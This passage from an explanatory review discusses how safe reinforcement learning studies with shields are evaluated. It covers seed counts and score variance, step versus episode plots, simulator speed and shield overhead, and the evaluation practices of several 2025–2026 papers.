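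Ten seeds may be too few to measure small differences reliably. In the two-dimensional docking results, the penalised agents trained without a shield, so the type of shield could not have affected their shield-off scores. The four groups still scored 68%, 69%, 93% and 76%. Unless their training differed in some unreported way, repeating the same experiment with ten seeds changed the average by up to 24 points. The drop from 92% to 34% is too large to attribute to this variation, but many smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

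### Episodes, steps and clock time

Plotting a learning curve against episodes instead of steps can also favour one method. Shielded games of Snake lasted longer early in training, which gave the agent more steps per game, so Könighofer and colleagues plotted results against steps. In docking, shielded agents can get fewer steps per episode, since some finished a flight in less than half the time that the penalised agents took.

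How much a shield lengthens training, relative to an unshielded run, depends on the simulator's speed as well as the shield's. Tomilin and colleagues built a simulator that runs at about 1 million steps per second on two tasks, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the tasks they compared. A shield that adds 10 microseconds per step would add 83 minutes to a run of 500 million steps. At 20,000 steps per second, the run takes about 7 hours without the shield, and the shield makes it 20% longer. At 1 million steps per second, the run takes about 8 minutes without the shield and 11 times as long with it.

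A shield must be fast to keep up with a fast simulator. *CBF-RL* replaces the usual optimisation with a formula so that its shield can run in 4,096 simulated environments at once. Online shields can be much slower. In Snake, an online shield always took less than a second to look 17 steps ahead, but took more than 10 seconds on average to look almost 30 steps ahead.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

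Recent papers avoid some of these faults, but not consistently. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained its own method and seven baselines with the same ten seeds. It used ten test episodes to choose one saved policy per seed, then measured that policy over 1,000 episodes. Because the second test is much longer, a lucky choice is unlikely to inflate the result.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used ten seeds, but it ran two of its baselines with their standard settings and a third with one change to those settings. The comparison is fair only if the new method received no more tuning than the baselines. Markgraf and colleagues tuned the methods in their projection experiments more evenly.

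*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists its seeds and used three, five or ten of them in its main driving experiments, depending on difficulty. It tested every agent in the same 50 driving scenarios, but these came from the training pool. In another simulator, the researchers could not reproduce the starting states, so they averaged over 200 random episodes. They also warn that identical reruns of one task can diverge substantially, which supports reading the docking results cautiously.

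Other recent shielding studies by Haroon et al., Ascari et al., and Hamel-De le Court et al. used fewer runs, with three for their main comparisons, while Brorholt et al. repeated each of theirs 100 times. *CBF-RL* tested its agents in 1,000 random environments but doesn't report the spread across training runs. Testing one policy a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its performance, but doesn't show how often training would produce a policy as good.

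*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced a Python library that adds a shield as a wrapper around a standard environment. A researcher can run the same policy with and without the wrapper, which makes it easier to test all four combinations. Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, so a fair baseline would use the same algorithm with every action allowed.
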